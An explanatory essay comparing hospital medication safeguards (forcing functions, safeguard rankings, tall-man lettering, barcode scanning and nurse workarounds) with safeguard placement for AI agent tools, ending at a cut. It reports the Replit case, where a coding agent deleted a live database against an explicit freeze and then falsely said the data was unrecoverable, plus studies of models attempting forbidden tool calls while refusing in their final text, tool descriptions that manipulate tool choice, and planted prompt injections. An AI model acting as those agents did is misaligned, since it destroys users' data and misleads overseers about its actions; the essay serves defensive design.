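# Forcing functions in medication safety and the design of tools for AI agents

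## Forcing functions and the ranking of safeguards

A forcing function is a design feature that blocks an action until a condition for doing it safely is met. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Hospitals have built forcing functions into syringes, infusion pumps and prescribing software because drug errors kept happening even among staff who knew the rules and meant to follow them. People who build tools for AI agents (language models that act on files, databases and online services) face some of the same choices.

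The drug nimodipine shows what is at stake in those choices. Doctors give it to patients with bleeding around the brain, and for years it came as a liquid-filled capsule. If the patient cannot swallow, a nurse draws the liquid out with a needle and syringe and pushes it into a feeding tube. But an ordinary syringe also fits an intravenous (IV) line, and nimodipine in a vein can stop the heart. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a boxed warning to the label, and the prescribing instructions advised staff to mark the syringe "Not for IV Use". FDA's *Serious medication errors from intravenous administration of nimodipine oral capsules* (2010) described continuing reports of these errors, some of them fatal. *Oral Medications Inadvertently Given via the Intravenous Route* (Shah-Mohammadi and Gaunt, 2013) gives the agency's count as 31 errors and 4 deaths between 1989 and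 2009. It also describes a death in Pennsylvania, where a nurse prepared the drug for a tube into the patient's stomach and then, at the bedside, injected it into a central vein.

A syringe made for oral use has a tip that does not fit an IV port, or, in the more cautious wording of ECRI's *Implement strategies to prevent persistent medication errors and hazards* (2024), does not attach easily or securely. Unlike a label, the tip is a physical barrier, but people mostly infer its protective effect from the shape of the parts. The Medical Letter wrote that the oral syringe supplied with a newer liquid form of nimodipine "should prevent" IV injection, which is an expectation, not a count of errors before and after. The barrier also works only if the nurse uses an oral syringe. ECRI reports that one nurse drew liquid oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, from a cup into an ordinary syringe.

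For agent tools the corresponding question is which harmful actions a designer can make impossible, and which the designer can only advise against.

### Slips, mistakes and forcing functions

The Pennsylvania nurse had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, which the psychologist Donald Norman calls a slip. He reserves the word "mistake" for an error in the plan itself. Shah-Mohammadi and Gaunt's 20 reports of oral drugs given into a vein also include what looks like a mistake in this sense. A nurse new to the ward did not know how to give liquid oxycodone and put it through the IV line, and the patient raised the matter with the staff.

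Agents can make the equivalent of both slips and mistakes. It is a slip if an agent plans to clear a test database but names the live one in its command. It is a mistake if the agent plans to clear the live database because this looks like the quickest way to get rid of an error message.

The distinction between slips and mistakes matters because a designer can block the wrong action only after deciding what the right one is. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), concludes that error-proofing works better on slips than on mistakes, and suggests in a footnote that "slip-proofing" might have been the better name.

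Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, defines a forcing function as a constraint that prevents the next step from happening if one stage fails. His basic example is a car that won't start without its key. He describes three kinds of forcing function.

An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. Opening a microwave's door cuts the power, and a car with an automatic gearbox will not leave Park until the driver presses the brake. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) mentions a hospital example, prescribing software that releases a prescription only after a pharmacist has checked it.

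A lock-in keeps an operation going when someone tries to end it too soon. A familiar example is a program that asks about unsaved work before it closes. Norman finds this prompt so dependable that he deliberately quits without saving and uses the prompt to save. Hospital examples are harder to find, but a discharge screen that stays open until the doctor has dealt with every drug on the patient's list would be one.

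A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. Norman's example is a ground-level gate on a public staircase, meant to keep people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement. Oral syringes and child-resistant caps on medicine bottles are also lockouts.

Forcing functions can be a nuisance, and Norman warns that people disable the ones that annoy them. Trains have a "dead man's switch", a control that the driver must hold down to keep the train moving. Some operators of equipment with such switches tied the control down or weighted the pedal, so designers made versions that need medium pressure or repeated presses. A workaround, such as tying down the switch, bypasses a safeguard in a way its designers did not intend, while an override is a bypass they provided.

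### Devices that stop and devices that warn

Manufacturers arrived at much the same idea. Shigeo Shingo, who helped to develop Toyota's production system, called it poka-yoke, which AHRQ translates as "avoiding inadvertent errors". In English it is usually called error-proofing or mistake-proofing, and it means designing a task so that an error cannot occur or is caught before it does damage.

The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Poka Yoke* divides the devices into those that shut the process down and those that warn. *A Brief Tutorial* gives an example of a shutdown device on a machine that welds nuts to metal parts. The machine passes a current through the nut, and if the nut is missing, no current flows and the machine stays idle. A warning device would instead sound a buzzer and leave the operator to respond.

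AHRQ divides safeguards more finely, into forced control, shutdown, warning and sensory alert, and prefers them in that order. In forced control, the shape of an object prevents incorrect use. The old 3.5-inch diskette, for example, fit into its drive only one way, so users needed no training or instructions, and those who inserted it correctly never noticed the safeguard. Such safeguards can be very cheap. AHRQ's *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes* puts the median cost of the 112 examples in Shingo's book at about $100 in 1986 money. Hospital barcode systems and electronic prescribing are safeguards of the same kind but are far more complex and expensive.

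In hospital software, a hard stop is a block that the user cannot dismiss, and a soft stop is a warning that the user can. When the block or warning concerns a number, such as a dose, people usually speak of hard and soft limits. The terms are sometimes used more loosely. Pharmacy Times' *The Best Error-prevention Tools for the Job*, from 2007, extends "hard stop" to pharmacy software that lets users past an alert once they have typed in a reason, which is really an override that takes a little extra effort.

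Shingo's term has since reached AI developers, whom Anthropic advises to "poka-yoke your tools".

### Two rankings of safeguards

The best-known ranking of safeguards against drug errors by strength comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects error reports and publishes advice. ISMP is an affiliate of ECRI, a larger safety organisation. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* (January 2026) sets out the current version. It has ten steps in three levels, which ISMP calls high, medium and low leverage.

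*NCPS Root Cause Analysis Tools* gives a similar ranking for teams that investigate accidents. It comes from the National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals. The table lists ISMP's ten steps from strongest to weakest, with the nearest Veterans Affairs entry beside each.

| ISMP level | Kind of safeguard | Example from ISMP | Nearest Veterans Affairs tier |
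|---|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions | Feeding-tube syringes that do not connect to IV tubing | Stronger |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Locked pockets in drug cabinets; tubing that stops the flow when it leaves the pump | No direct match |
| High | Automation and computerisation | Barcode scanning before a nurse gives a drug | Intermediate (software changes) |
| Medium | Standardisation and protocols | Standard order sets and drug concentrations | Stronger |
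| Medium | Redundancies | Independent double-check of a high-alert drug | Intermediate |
| Medium | Warnings, alerts, reminders and checklists | Soft stop when a pump setting exceeds the normal limit | Weaker (warnings); intermediate (checklists) |
| Low | Rules and policies | A written policy on checking patient identity | Weaker |
| Low | Education | Safety training for new staff | Weaker |
| Low | Available information | Subscriptions to drug reference websites | No direct match |
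| Low | Suggestions to "be more careful" | Reminding staff to read the label | No direct match |

ISMP ranks safeguards by how much they depend on people. High-leverage safeguards change the system so that the person at the bedside doesn't have to remember anything. One of ISMP's examples is a hard stop in the prescribing software for vincristine, a cancer drug that is deadly if it goes into the spinal fluid. The software sets the route to intravenous and doesn't let anyone change it. Medium-leverage safeguards need both a working system and an alert person, while low-leverage ones depend on the person. ISMP concedes that high-leverage safeguards take more money and planning, and it recommends combining safeguards from several levels because one is rarely enough. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's one-page *NCPS Patient Safety Intervention Hierarchy* gives much the same rationale,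 ranking actions that don't rely on memory or vigilance as stronger than those that do.

The two lists agree on the strongest and weakest safeguards but differ on many in between. Veterans Affairs puts standardising equipment in its top tier and warnings in its weakest, while ISMP puts both in the middle. The Veterans Affairs top tier also includes "tangible involvement" by leadership, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against relying on people.

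Small differences in how staff carry out a measure can also change its rank. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, a later version of the Veterans Affairs list with examples, rates a dose check as an intermediate action if two nurses calculate the dose independently, but as a weak one if the second person only reviews the first one's calculation.

### What the rankings rest on

Both rankings rest mostly on engineering reasoning and expert judgement. Neither comes with trials comparing its levels. ISMP says its order is based on human factors engineering, and its article cites only the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error. The Veterans Affairs guide lists three sources: the centre's own handbook, a technical report on maintenance errors for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a book on root cause analysis.

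Similar safeguards have been classified differently over time, which suggests that the ranking involves judgement. The 2007 article, by an ISMP editor, counts software that requires a typed reason before an override as a forcing function. ISMP's 2026 table places a drug cabinet that requires a reason before releasing a paralysing drug one level lower, with the warnings.

AHRQ cites one manufacturer, TRW, that cut its defects from 288 per million parts to 2. But this is a before-and-after figure from a single company, and it isn't evidence for the order in which hospital lists rank safeguards. AHRQ expects safeguards to be harder to design in hospitals, where processes vary from one practitioner to the next and a designer has fewer predictable elements to check against.

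Liberati and colleagues studied which safeguards hospital staff choose for themselves. Between 2014 and 2016, they followed four clinical teams in NHS hospitals, all trained to look for hazards before an accident happened. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. The teams planned 42 measures in total, which the researchers sorted using a five-tier hierarchy from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, similar to the two rankings above. Thirty-five were in the "administrative" tier, which counts as weak. Six were engineering controls, including the pharmacist check described earlier. One was a substitution, which replaced a mixed stock of pumps used to prevent clots, and none were in the top tier.

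Liberati and colleagues think the fault may lie in the ranking of safeguards rather than in hospitals' ability to design them, for three reasons. The ranking sorts measures by surface features, so a lecture and an immersive team simulation both count as "training". It ignores whether a measure suits its hazard. When staff err because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may do more than any equipment. It also leaves out what helps a measure become established on a real ward, such as support from managers and influential clinicians.

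These are fair points, but the study did not measure whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm, so it gives reasons to doubt the ranking without showing that the "weak" measures worked. The idea also remains in use despite the criticism. *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, published in January 2026, describes NHS training that encouraged patient safety specialists to use a hierarchy of controls, and 483 of them completed it. The rankings also consider the effort of installing a hard stop but give little weight to the harm it does when it blocks something it should allow. One trial of a hard stop on drug orders ended early because the block delayed treatment that patients needed.

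The top and bottom of the safeguard ranking are easy to believe, but it is unclear exactly where a checklist ranks against a standard order set.

### Where a safeguard can sit around an AI agent

An AI agent works in a loop. A developer gives a language model a task and a list of tools. Each tool is an ordinary software function with a name, a plain-language description and a set of arguments it accepts. The model only produces output, which can include tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as deleting a particular file or sending a particular message. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result to the model. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task is done or something halts it.

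The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to services such as calendars and databases. Each service describes its tools in a common format, and any agent whose software supports the standard can find and call them.

Suppose a company does not want its agent to delete customer records. It has four places to put a safeguard:

- In the instructions, by writing "never delete customer records" in the general prompt or in a tool's description.
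- In the tool, by offering a function that archives records and has no option to delete them.
- In the software around the model, by checking each call before it runs and rejecting deletions, or holding them until a person approves.
- In the service that receives the call, by giving the agent a database login that has no right to delete.

Of these safeguards, the written instruction is the equivalent of a boxed warning, and it protects the records only as long as the model's output complies with it. The other three can stop a call whatever the model produces, but they differ in what they cover. Removing deletion from one tool achieves little if the agent also has a command line that reaches the same database. The restricted login covers both the tool and the command line, provided the agent cannot obtain a login with more permissions.

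It is debatable how far the hospital ranking applies to AI agents, since its rationale is that people forget and lose concentration. A model does not get tired, and a developer can repeat an instruction to it at every step, which no hospital can do with a nurse. But a model's output still varies between runs, so an instruction makes a bad tool call less likely without ruling it out. That part of the reasoning does not depend on human memory. Liberati and colleagues' point about fit also seems to apply. If an agent clears the live database because nothing in its tools distinguished live from test, a better tool description addresses the cause, whereas a block would save the data but leave the agent still unable to tell the two databases apart.

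The comparison is weakest where somebody is trying to cause harm. These hospital safeguards are designed for honest errors by nurses who would be glad to be stopped. An agent may read a web page or an email in which an attacker has planted instructions, and those can steer it towards harmful actions that the safeguards don't block. AHRQ cautions that mistake-proofing does not block events that nobody anticipated, and attackers look for exactly those events. Even the operators who defeated the dead man's switch with a heavy object were not attackers. A tool that makes the wrong call awkward is a decent defence against slips, but a developer also needs the methods of computer security to defend against a determined attacker.

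## Tall-man lettering and warnings in tool descriptions

Some drug errors happen because two names look alike. A hurried reader can mistake dopamine for dobutamine, which also supports a failing circulation but works differently. Tall-man lettering capitalizes the part of each name that differs, as in DOPamine and DOBUTamine. In *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter estimate that wrong-drug errors occur in about one per thousand prescriptions dispensed to outpatients and one per thousand hospital orders. Most of these errors do little harm, but a few are fatal.

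Tall-man lettering changes only how a drug's name looks. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial can still open it, draw up the drug and inject it. The boxed warning on nimodipine has the same limitation, but hospitals have used tall-man lettering for about two decades and researchers have tested it fairly often, so there is some evidence on how much a text-only safeguard can do.

### Which letters become capitals

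In its list of look-alike names, ISMP (2023) follows the CD3 rule where it can. Working from the left, it capitalises everything from the point where the names start to differ by two or more letters. Then, working from the right, it returns any shared ending of two or more letters to lower case. The antidepressants fluoxetine and duloxetine differ from the first letter and share the ending "oxetine", so they become FLUoxetine and DULoxetine. If the names share no ending, ISMP capitalises only the middle, as in traMADol and traZODone. It looks for an alternative when the rule produces names that are hard to read or still too similar. The FDA's DOPamine and DOBUTamine don't fit the rule, since both capitalise the shared "do".

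In theory, capitals draw attention to the letters that differ and make the two words less alike in shape. If so, they can help only with visual errors, and not when a nurse mishears a name over the phone or remembers the wrong one.

The FDA began recommending tall-man lettering in 2001. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended the practice in 2007 without requiring it, and ISMP has kept its own list of tall-man names since 2008. The World Health Organization has also endorsed it. These organizations acted with little evidence that it reduced errors. Lambert and colleagues counted only two published studies that had measured error rates by 2007. The studies tested a total of 88 laypeople, and one of the two found fewer errors.

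### What the experiments found

*A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) covers 16 studies, 11 of them on tall-man lettering. The table gives its main error rates.

| Year | Participants and condition | Errors with tall-man letters | Errors in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 20 laypeople, mock drug packs | 3.0% | 7.8% |
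| 2006 | 28 laypeople, names in black print | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| 2009 | 102 laypeople | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 2010 | 56 younger and older adults, pairs of different names | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| 2010 | 127 health professionals, target name absent | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 2010 | The same 127, target name present | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 2011 | 144 health professionals | 16–18%, depending on the letters capitalised | 22% |
| 2014 | 40 engineering students | 8.0% | 24.2% |
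| 2014 | 40 pharmacy students | 4.5% | 9.8% |

In most rows, people did better with the capitals, but some of the gains are tiny. In the 2009 experiment, people made more errors with tall-man letters, a statistically significant difference. Larmené-Beld and colleagues suspect that participants made too few errors for a benefit to show, and that one of the samples was too small. That may be right, though the 127 health professionals made even fewer errors and the review counts their result in favour of tall-man letters. A 2013 experiment, which counted correct selections instead of errors, found practically no difference, with or without time pressure. Across nine comparisons of speed, people responded faster with tall-man letters in three, slower in two and at about the same speed in four.

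In *The influence of 'Tall Man' lettering on errors of visual perception* (2011), Darker, Gerrett and colleagues tested 133 participants and found that names printed entirely in capitals did as well as tall-man names. The benefit may therefore come from bigger letters and have little to do with marking the difference between names. In the 2014 experiment with engineering students, plain boldface (5.1% errors) and colour (4.8%) both led to fewer errors than tall-man lettering (8.0%), and bold tall-man letters led to the fewest (3.3%).

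Another problem, according to Lambert and colleagues, is that some participants knew what the capitals were for. In one study, tall-man lettering had no effect until the experimenters explained its purpose. A nurse near the end of a long shift probably can't keep that purpose in mind the way a participant in a short experiment can. Lambert and colleagues also count the experiments differently from the review and get a less favorable result, with fewer errors in eight of 13. They suspect that some null results were never published.

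### The search for an effect in hospitals

*Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* (Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues, 2015) looked for an effect on real prescriptions, using pharmacy records of more than 1.6 million hospitalisations at 42 US children's hospitals from 2004 to 2012. The records do not show which orders were errors, so the researchers looked for switches between drugs with similar names. For example, if a child got hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for one day and then hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, for three, a doctor may have chosen the wrong name and somebody may have caught it the next day. The researchers counted switches like this within four-day windows, for 11 pairs of names, and compared the trend before and after the Joint Commission's recommendation in 2007.

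The researchers found no measurable fall in the rate of switches over the nine years, and no break around 2007. *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy*, an account from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study's senior researcher worked, gives the overall rate as about 0.9 switches per 1,000 hospitalisations.

In an editorial accompanying this study, Lambert and colleagues praise its scale but doubt that it settles the matter. Their most serious objection is that nobody knows whether, when or for which names each hospital introduced tall-man lettering. If many hospitals never adopted it for these 11 pairs, the flat line is evidence about adoption, not about whether the capitals work. The method also detects only errors that staff noticed and corrected within four days, and no one checked patients' charts to confirm that the switches were errors. Zhong and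 colleagues also converted brand names to generic ones. Prozac and Prograf look alike, but their generic names, fluoxetine and tacrolimus, do not, so a hospital that ordered by generic name could hardly have made that error.

Evidence since then has not resolved the question. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Combination of Tall-man Lettering and Symbol Prefixing to Improve Drug Identification*, still described earlier results as mixed when introducing their own small experiment with 26 outpatient pharmacists. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, used the FDA's own software to score 95 pairs on the FDA and ISMP lists and found that only about half were highly similar. Morphine and HYDROmorphone score 56 out of 100, well below the threshold of 70 for high similarity, yet staff continue to confuse them and patients have died.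 If something other than spelling causes some of these errors, better typography does not address their cause.

ISMP replies that waiting for irrefutable proof undervalues the existing evidence, and that the technique is simple enough to use as one measure among many. Lambert and colleagues respond that even a harmless measure takes up the time of hospital software staff, who could be installing something better. Both sides want a proper trial. As of 2023, ISMP was taking part in a four-year study of tall-man lettering, paid for by the FDA and led by Lambert.

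Tall-man lettering probably reduces misreading a little, especially when people are looking for the difference. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to fewer patients receiving the wrong drug.

### What an agent has to go on

An agent normally sees a tool's name, description and arguments but not its code, and a developer can use any of the three visible parts as a label. Suppose an agent has two functions called "reset_db_1" and "reset_db_2", one for a test database and one for the live one. Renaming them "reset_test_database" and "reset_live_customer_database" is the nearest equivalent to tall-man lettering, because it puts the difference into the words the agent must write to make the call. A line in the description, such as "permanently deletes customer records", is closer to a boxed warning, but neither it nor the renaming makes the live database harder to delete.

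Since a revision in March 2025, MCP has also let services attach machine-readable hints to their tools. A service can declare that a tool is "read-only", meaning it changes nothing, or "destructive", meaning it may delete or overwrite things rather than only add to them. A tool with no hints counts as destructive by default. The software around the model can use the hints to decide, for instance, which calls to run immediately and which to show to a person first.

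But nothing ensures that a hint matches what the function does. A careless developer can add a delete option to a tool and leave the "read-only" label in place, and a hostile one can put that label on a tool that wipes a disk. The MCP specification therefore requires client software to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Anybody can publish an MCP server and describe its tools however they like, whereas a US drug manufacturer, as ISMP notes, needs FDA approval to change a label.

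### The Replit deletion

Developers also write rules into the prompt or the conversation itself. The best-known failure of such a rule happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

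Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's output, which included an admission that it had broken the instruction and an explanation that it had panicked. The output also included a false statement that nobody could restore the data, which Lemkin later recovered with a rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

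Both parties agree that the agent deleted the data, but the account of the freeze and of what the agent did next is Lemkin's. The talk of panic is weak evidence, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one. The freeze matters for tool design because it was only text, and the agent could still delete the live database after Lemkin declared it. The promised separation of databases would change what the agent can reach.

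### How far wording changes what agents do

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tried to measure how often written rules fail. They gave six models mock tools for work in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance. For each field they wrote seven requests for forbidden data or actions, five of which used known tricks for getting a model to break its rules. They ran every request with a neutral prompt, with an added paragraph of safety rules, and with a paragraph urging the model to use its tools freely. The safety rules required the model to check that each action was authorised, leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had permission, and explain a refusal instead of calling tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

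| Model | Neutral prompt | With safety rules | With urging to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

One paragraph of text substantially improved every model's results, by up to 42 percentage points for GPT-5.2. Even with that paragraph, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in more than a quarter of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in one run out of 20. A paragraph of encouragement made five of the six models worse. The sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, improved, mainly because it made fewer tool calls of any kind.

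Avoiding tools accounts for much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead too. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models stayed clean only 11% to 24% of the time.

The paper's title refers to a gap between words and actions. Even with the safety rules in place, in 219 runs a model attempted a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final text. Cartagena and Teixeira concede that in some of these runs the model may have looked first and then declined to pass on what it found. That still breaches a privacy rule, because the query has already run, and a developer who reads only the agent's final message may think the rule held.

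These were mostly hostile requests, which are a poor match for a nurse misreading a label. The study's control runs, in which users asked for things the agent was allowed to do, are a better match. The forbidden-action checks flagged 147 of these 3,887 runs, or 3.8%. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 was asked to verify a single logging setting, retrieved it, and then requested the entire configuration. Cartagena and Teixeira count these runs as false positives, but this one looks much like a slip. The rate was 1.8% with the neutral prompt and 1.9% with the safety rules, against 7.7% when the prompt urged tool use. The rules therefore made no clear difference, though with so few cases a small benefit could have gone undetected. The written rule seems to have worked mainly on requests that already looked wrong.

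A tool's description strongly affects whether a model picks it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), also circulated as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues offered models two identical tools and edited the description of one. They ran each of 258 test cases with the tools in both orders, because models favour whichever comes first. When they added a sentence calling one tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited one in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits, including claims of popularity and active maintenance, raised the ratio to about 12 to one.

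An example of how to use the tool gives the model real information, but it moved GPT-4.1 much less than a boast did, to 47.3% against 41.9%. The experiment is a limited guide to safeguards, because either choice was harmless and no description contained a warning. Still, it suggests that a carefully worded caution on one tool has to compete with whatever the makers of other tools have written.

Wording matters more to an agent than capitals do to a nurse, because a nurse can also go by the vial's colour, size and place on the shelf, draw on years of practice, or ask a colleague. A model has only the tool's definition and the text the tool returns, and it tends to trust both too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that three kinds of tool returned to 14 models. On average, the models adopted the false result more than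 a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. A developer who writes clear names and honest descriptions improves most of the information the model relies on, and so gains more than hospitals did from tall-man lettering, but anyone else who can write into that text has the same influence over the model.

Cartagena and Teixeira wrote in their tool descriptions that the tools accessed sensitive data, but the models called them anyway. The researchers suggest adding machine-readable labels for privacy and reversibility, which they say tool formats lack. MCP's hints already cover some of this, though not privacy, and the researchers leave open whether such labels would change a model's behaviour. They did test software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted those calls about as often as without it, but with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which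 a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

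## Barcode scanning and checks before an agent's action runs

Software can block a forbidden tool call after the model has chosen it and before it takes effect. Barcode medication administration gives hospitals a check at the same point. A nurse at the bedside scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and software compares both with the doctor's order before the patient gets the dose.

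Tall-man lettering helps only if the nurse notices the capitals, but a barcode scanner can catch a mix-up the nurse has missed. If a nurse scans dobutamine for a patient who should get dopamine, the software raises an alert because the two drugs have different barcodes, even though their names look alike.

### From the order to the record

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied the technology at five American hospitals. Products differ in their details, but the procedure runs roughly like this:

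1. A doctor orders a drug and a pharmacist enters the order. It then appears in the electronic administration record, which lists what each patient should receive and when.
2. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, fetches the drug and checks its label against the list by eye.
3. The nurse scans the barcode on the drug and the one on the patient's wristband.
4. The software compares the scans with the order, looking for the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.
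5. If something doesn't match, the equipment sounds an alarm or displays a warning. The nurse either fixes the problem or overrides the alert and enters a reason.
6. The nurse gives the drug and records it. A central database keeps every alert, override and dose.

The nurse can enter a reason and carry on, so the alert is a soft stop, even though ISMP puts barcode scanning in its top level.

Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, point out that the nurse has to finish the checks before giving the drug, and has to deal with one patient at a time. Scanning afterwards may accurately record an error that has already happened. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, a study of a British barcode programme, lists scanning after use among the problems that hospitals found hardest to fix. A nurse who prepares several patients'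 drugs together can scan one patient's wristband correctly and then give that patient someone else's tablets.

### Errors a scan can and cannot catch

The scan can catch a drug meant for another patient, a drug nobody ordered, the wrong strength of tablet, or a dose given too early. It can also catch a drug the doctor has since cancelled, if the cancellation is in the record.

Barcode scanning at the bedside cannot catch a mistake in the order itself. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose and the pharmacy supplies it, every barcode will match and the scan will confirm the dose. Other software may flag the dose earlier.

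The scanner also reads the label, not the contents. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses found in a review of 11 qualitative studies from six countries. A correctly labelled syringe filled with the wrong drug passes the check. The scanner also doesn't measure how much the nurse injects, so it can miss a wrong dose. Koppel and colleagues describe wards that stocked morphine in 10 mg syringes when the order was for 4 mg.

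Barcode scanning also doesn't check what the nurse does after the scan. The Pennsylvania nurse who injected nimodipine into a vein had the right drug for the right patient, so scanning both would probably have raised no alert.

### What scanning changed in one hospital

Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, compared errors on units of an American teaching hospital before and after it introduced scanners together with an electronic administration record. The units were not randomised. According to Wang (2011), in *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors*, research nurses followed staff nurses on their rounds over nine months in 2005, recorded the drugs given, and compared their notes with the doctors' orders. If a research nurse saw that an error was about to happen, she intervened, and the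 error still counted. A panel of clinicians judged how much harm each error could have done.

The researchers observed 14,041 administrations and reviewed 3,082 copied orders.

| Type of error | Without the system | With the system | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration errors, except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | 41.4% |
| Potentially harmful errors, except timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
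| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% | 100% |

Timing errors also fell, by 27.3%, but the rate of potentially harmful ones did not change significantly.

The scanner probably had little to do with the most dramatic result, the disappearance of copying errors. Staff had been copying doctors' orders by hand onto the paper record that nurses used, and the electronic record made this unnecessary. Removing the step where people made the mistake is a stronger safeguard than adding a check. The hospital introduced the electronic record and the scanner together, so the study cannot separate their effects in the other two rows.

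Wang also cautions that the study covered a single hospital, which already had electronic prescribing and barcode checks in its pharmacy, and that the staff nurses knew they were being watched. A panel judged potential harm, and nobody counted actual injuries. Nurses on the units with scanners gave 20% of doses without scanning, so the 6.8% is the error rate under partial use. Full use might have led to fewer errors, though the study doesn't show how many fewer.

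Later research broadly agrees, though the results vary a lot. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) reports that four systematic reviews suggest scanning may reduce wrong-dose, wrong-drug, wrong-patient and wrong-route errors but has little effect on timing errors.

Most of those studies are American, and their results may not transfer to Britain. American hospitals mostly get drugs in single-dose packages, but British wards keep stock in the manufacturers' original packs, and some patients bring medicines from home whose barcodes differ from those on the hospital's stock. Mahmoud and colleagues are therefore evaluating scanning at three NHS trusts. They planned to have observers watch 1,200 doses at each trust, on wards with high, medium and low use of the scanners. A panel would then match the alert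 logs with the observers' records to decide which alerts responded to a potential error and which were spurious. The logs aren't enough to decide this, because a nurse who overrides an alert may be making a mistake or may be dealing sensibly with a bad barcode. The researchers scheduled the observations for the second half of 2025 and the final analysis for early 2026.

### How nurses get past the scanner

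Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses skipped steps, such as scanning the wristband before giving a drug. Some recorded a dose before the patient had swallowed it. Others added steps the designers had not planned, such as printing extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and sticking them on doorframes, carts and clipboards. One nurse wore several patients' barcodes on a sleeve like bangles.

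The researchers also listed 31 causes, most of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries died. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses took the scanner inside and left the screen with the warnings in the corridor. Sometimes a second label with a reminder to scan the barcode covered it.

Overrides were common as well. In one month of logs from four hospitals, covering about 308,000 drug administrations, nurses overrode the drug check in 10.3% of cases. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs. For more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, nurses gave the reason that the barcode would not scan. However, the reasons in such logs may not be the real causes. One problem reported in ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, which drew 93 responses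 after an invitation in March 2026, was that nurses often pick the first reason on the menu.

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018, published online in 2017) observed 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals for *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Nurses used at least one workaround in 66% of cases, though a later analysis of the same number of administrations, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, reports 62.7%. The odds of an error were about three times as high when there was a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

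That is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the workarounds caused the errors. About 78% of the errors were omissions, doses the patient never got, and it is hard to see how skipping a scan would make a nurse skip a dose. A rushed round could cause both. The later analysis found workarounds much more often between 6 and 10 in the evening than in the morning, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

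For *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues spent 91 shifts or part-shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. Nurses described workarounds both as unsafe rule-breaking and as the mark of an expert who puts the patient first. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw on the wards, which is a good reason to trust observation over questionnaires on this subject.

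### Why the check needs an independent record

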